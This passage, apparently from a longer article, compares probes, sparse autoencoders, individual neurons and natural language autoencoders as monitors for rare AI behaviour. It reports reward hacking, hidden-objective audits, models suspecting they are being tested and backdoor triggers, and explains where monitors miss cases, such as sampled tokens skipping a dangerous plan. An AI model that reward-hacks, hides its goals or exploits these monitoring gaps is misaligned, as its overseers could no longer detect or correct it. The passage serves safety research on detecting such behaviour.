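A probe avoids most of the problems with sparsity because it detects one property and does not reconstruct activations. The simplest kind takes the average activation vector on examples with the behaviour, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the difference as a direction. Its score for a new token is the inner product of that direction with the token's activation vector.

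The behaviour's natural frequency does not limit how well the probe learns, because researchers can write the training examples. If a model does something once in a billion tokens, they can write 1,000 examples of it, whereas an SAE's training set of 8 billion ordinary tokens would contain about eight. Interference can still cause false readings in a probe, though training it on varied examples without the behaviour can reduce them.

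In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAEs did, including in prompts unlike the training data. The team then deprioritised SAE research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards directly solving safety problems. The harmful-intent result is strong evidence against using an SAE to detect a property that researchers can already label, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

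The interpretability company Goodfire has since used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) identified a direction for this behaviour using simple synthetic code examples. On internet text, the direction responded most strongly to passages about related ideas, such as computers built to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. The probes caught cases that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they also worked well on examples outside their training data.

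That is encouraging for unlabelled behaviour, because a new form of cheating may resemble an old one internally. But reward hacking was common in these tests, appearing in 50% to 96% of attempts depending on the model and benchmark. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If half of all attempts involved reward hacking, almost 99% of its alerts would be correct. If only 1 in 100,000 did, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts would be correct.

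### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Two groups challenged that assumption in November 2026, mainly by studying what a neuron contributes to the model's computation as well as what makes it fire.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds to inputs that look unrelated but promotes the same output, "John", whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer.

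*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%, so its neurons were already close to sparse without any added penalty. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

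That accuracy is good enough for a description but too low for an alarm. If the error rate were the same whether or not the neuron fired, predictions for a neuron that fires in 1 of 10,000 passages would include more than 500 false alarms for each correct one. An alarm can read the neuron's activation directly, but its users still need to know what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare function involving tornadoes, which a description based mainly on common activations could miss.

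To detect harmful text, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

This comparison works without anyone guessing the behaviour in advance, but it needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour. Neurons also have an advantage over SAE latents for detecting rare behaviour, because the model learns them from its own training data, while an SAE is trained separately and could miss the behaviour. But the behaviour may be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

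### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies to make the reconstructed vector as close as possible to the original, and their NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance. They use no sparsity penalty, but the verbalizer still has to leave things out because each description is limited to about 500 tokens.

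NLAs did better than SAEs in the hidden-objective audit. Without access to the target's training data, auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, which was not in the NLA's training text.

The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the synthetic documents, whereas the SAE had to learn its directions from activations on generic text. This is an advantage of the method, because it would also hold in a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. Even with an NLA, more than 80% of audits failed.

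The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA about two thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned specific habits but not reward models, so an investigator who examined only that layer would have missed the motive.

NLA descriptions also contain fabrications. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred on nearby tokens. Checking for recurrence is little help when a rare behaviour shows up on only one token.

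The other obstacle is compute. The NLA writes a description of about 500 tokens for each token it reads, so reading a billion tokens would mean writing 500 billion. If it read only the roughly 100,000 alerts from the lightweight monitor described earlier, it would write about 50 million, but it could then catch only what that monitor had flagged.

Checking a random sample of tokens is a poor substitute for checking all of them. If 10 tokens in a response of 5,000 reveal a dangerous plan, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem when they sampled 50 tokens per response to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, the NLA detected such suspicions less often than the model stated them openly, apparently because the sample missed the relevant passage.

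### What each tool needs for an unlabelled behaviour

| Tool | What the tool needs | What the investigator must do | Main weakness for rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Enough examples in its training data to learn the feature | Notice the right latent and work out what it means | Missing or silent latents |
| Probe | An internal signal shared with some labelled behaviour | Guess which known behaviour is similar | Misses behaviour with a different signal |
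| Neurons | A few neurons that contribute clearly to the behaviour | Search the descriptions, or compare with an earlier model | Descriptions may omit rare functions |
| NLA | A verbalizer that can put the feature into words | Choose the layer and tokens, then check the claims | Too expensive to run on every token |

Training an SAE requires no labels, but using one to flag a behaviour automatically requires someone to choose which latent to monitor. For a behaviour that nobody has imagined, an SAE or an NLA is therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious conversation than for monitoring millions of ordinary ones. SAEs and NLAs can also fail for different reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger in words even when other methods can detect it.

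Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards safety research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Anthropic had warned in May that one kind of activation reading, NLA descriptions, may be wrong about a model's internal reasoning, and said that its researchers try to confirm these descriptions by other methods before relying on them.

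The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Checks before relying on an SAE

The easiest check is to run the encoder on examples of the behaviour and see whether the chosen latent fires. Bal's results show why a latent with a similar direction is not enough. If the latent fires, the next step is to switch it off and see whether the behaviour changes. Bal recommends repeating these tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because a latent that worked in one version may not work in the next.

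Anyone with enough compute for several training runs should also train SAEs at several values of L0 and with at least two sparsity rules, then compare which tokens each SAE flags. If an alert disappears when the rule changes, the penalty may have created it, as L1 did with many of the apparently new concepts in the crosscoder study. Agreement between the SAEs is weaker evidence, because they could all have absorbed the same feature.

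Planting known rare features tests for misses directly:

1. Choose some random directions, and strengths typical of real features.
2. Add each direction to the activation vectors of a fixed share of tokens, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.
3. Train the SAE on the altered activations with its usual settings.
4. Measure how often a latent fires when each planted feature is present, and how often it fires otherwise.

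In a run of 8 billion tokens, a feature planted on 1 token in 10 million would appear 800 times. Random directions are probably easier to learn than real features, so some planted features should occur only alongside a common one, which would also test for absorption. This procedure does not test the link between features and behaviour. That would require a model with a planted behaviour, like the target of Anthropic's audits, but one that rarely shows it.

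Results should list misses by how often the behaviour occurs, because an average can hide a complete failure on rare cases. If a test contains 950 common cases and 50 rare ones, a monitor that catches every common case and no rare ones scores 95%. The number of cases at each frequency also matters, because a monitor that catches all 20 rare cases in a test could still miss up to 14% of such cases, with 95% confidence.

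The false-alarm rate needs a much larger test. To show with the same confidence that a monitor raises at most 1 false alarm per 12.5 million tokens, a researcher would have to run it on about 37 million harmless tokens without an alert, assuming false alarms occur independently. A probe trained on the same examples should go through the same tests, since an SAE that does no better than the probe adds little as a monitor.
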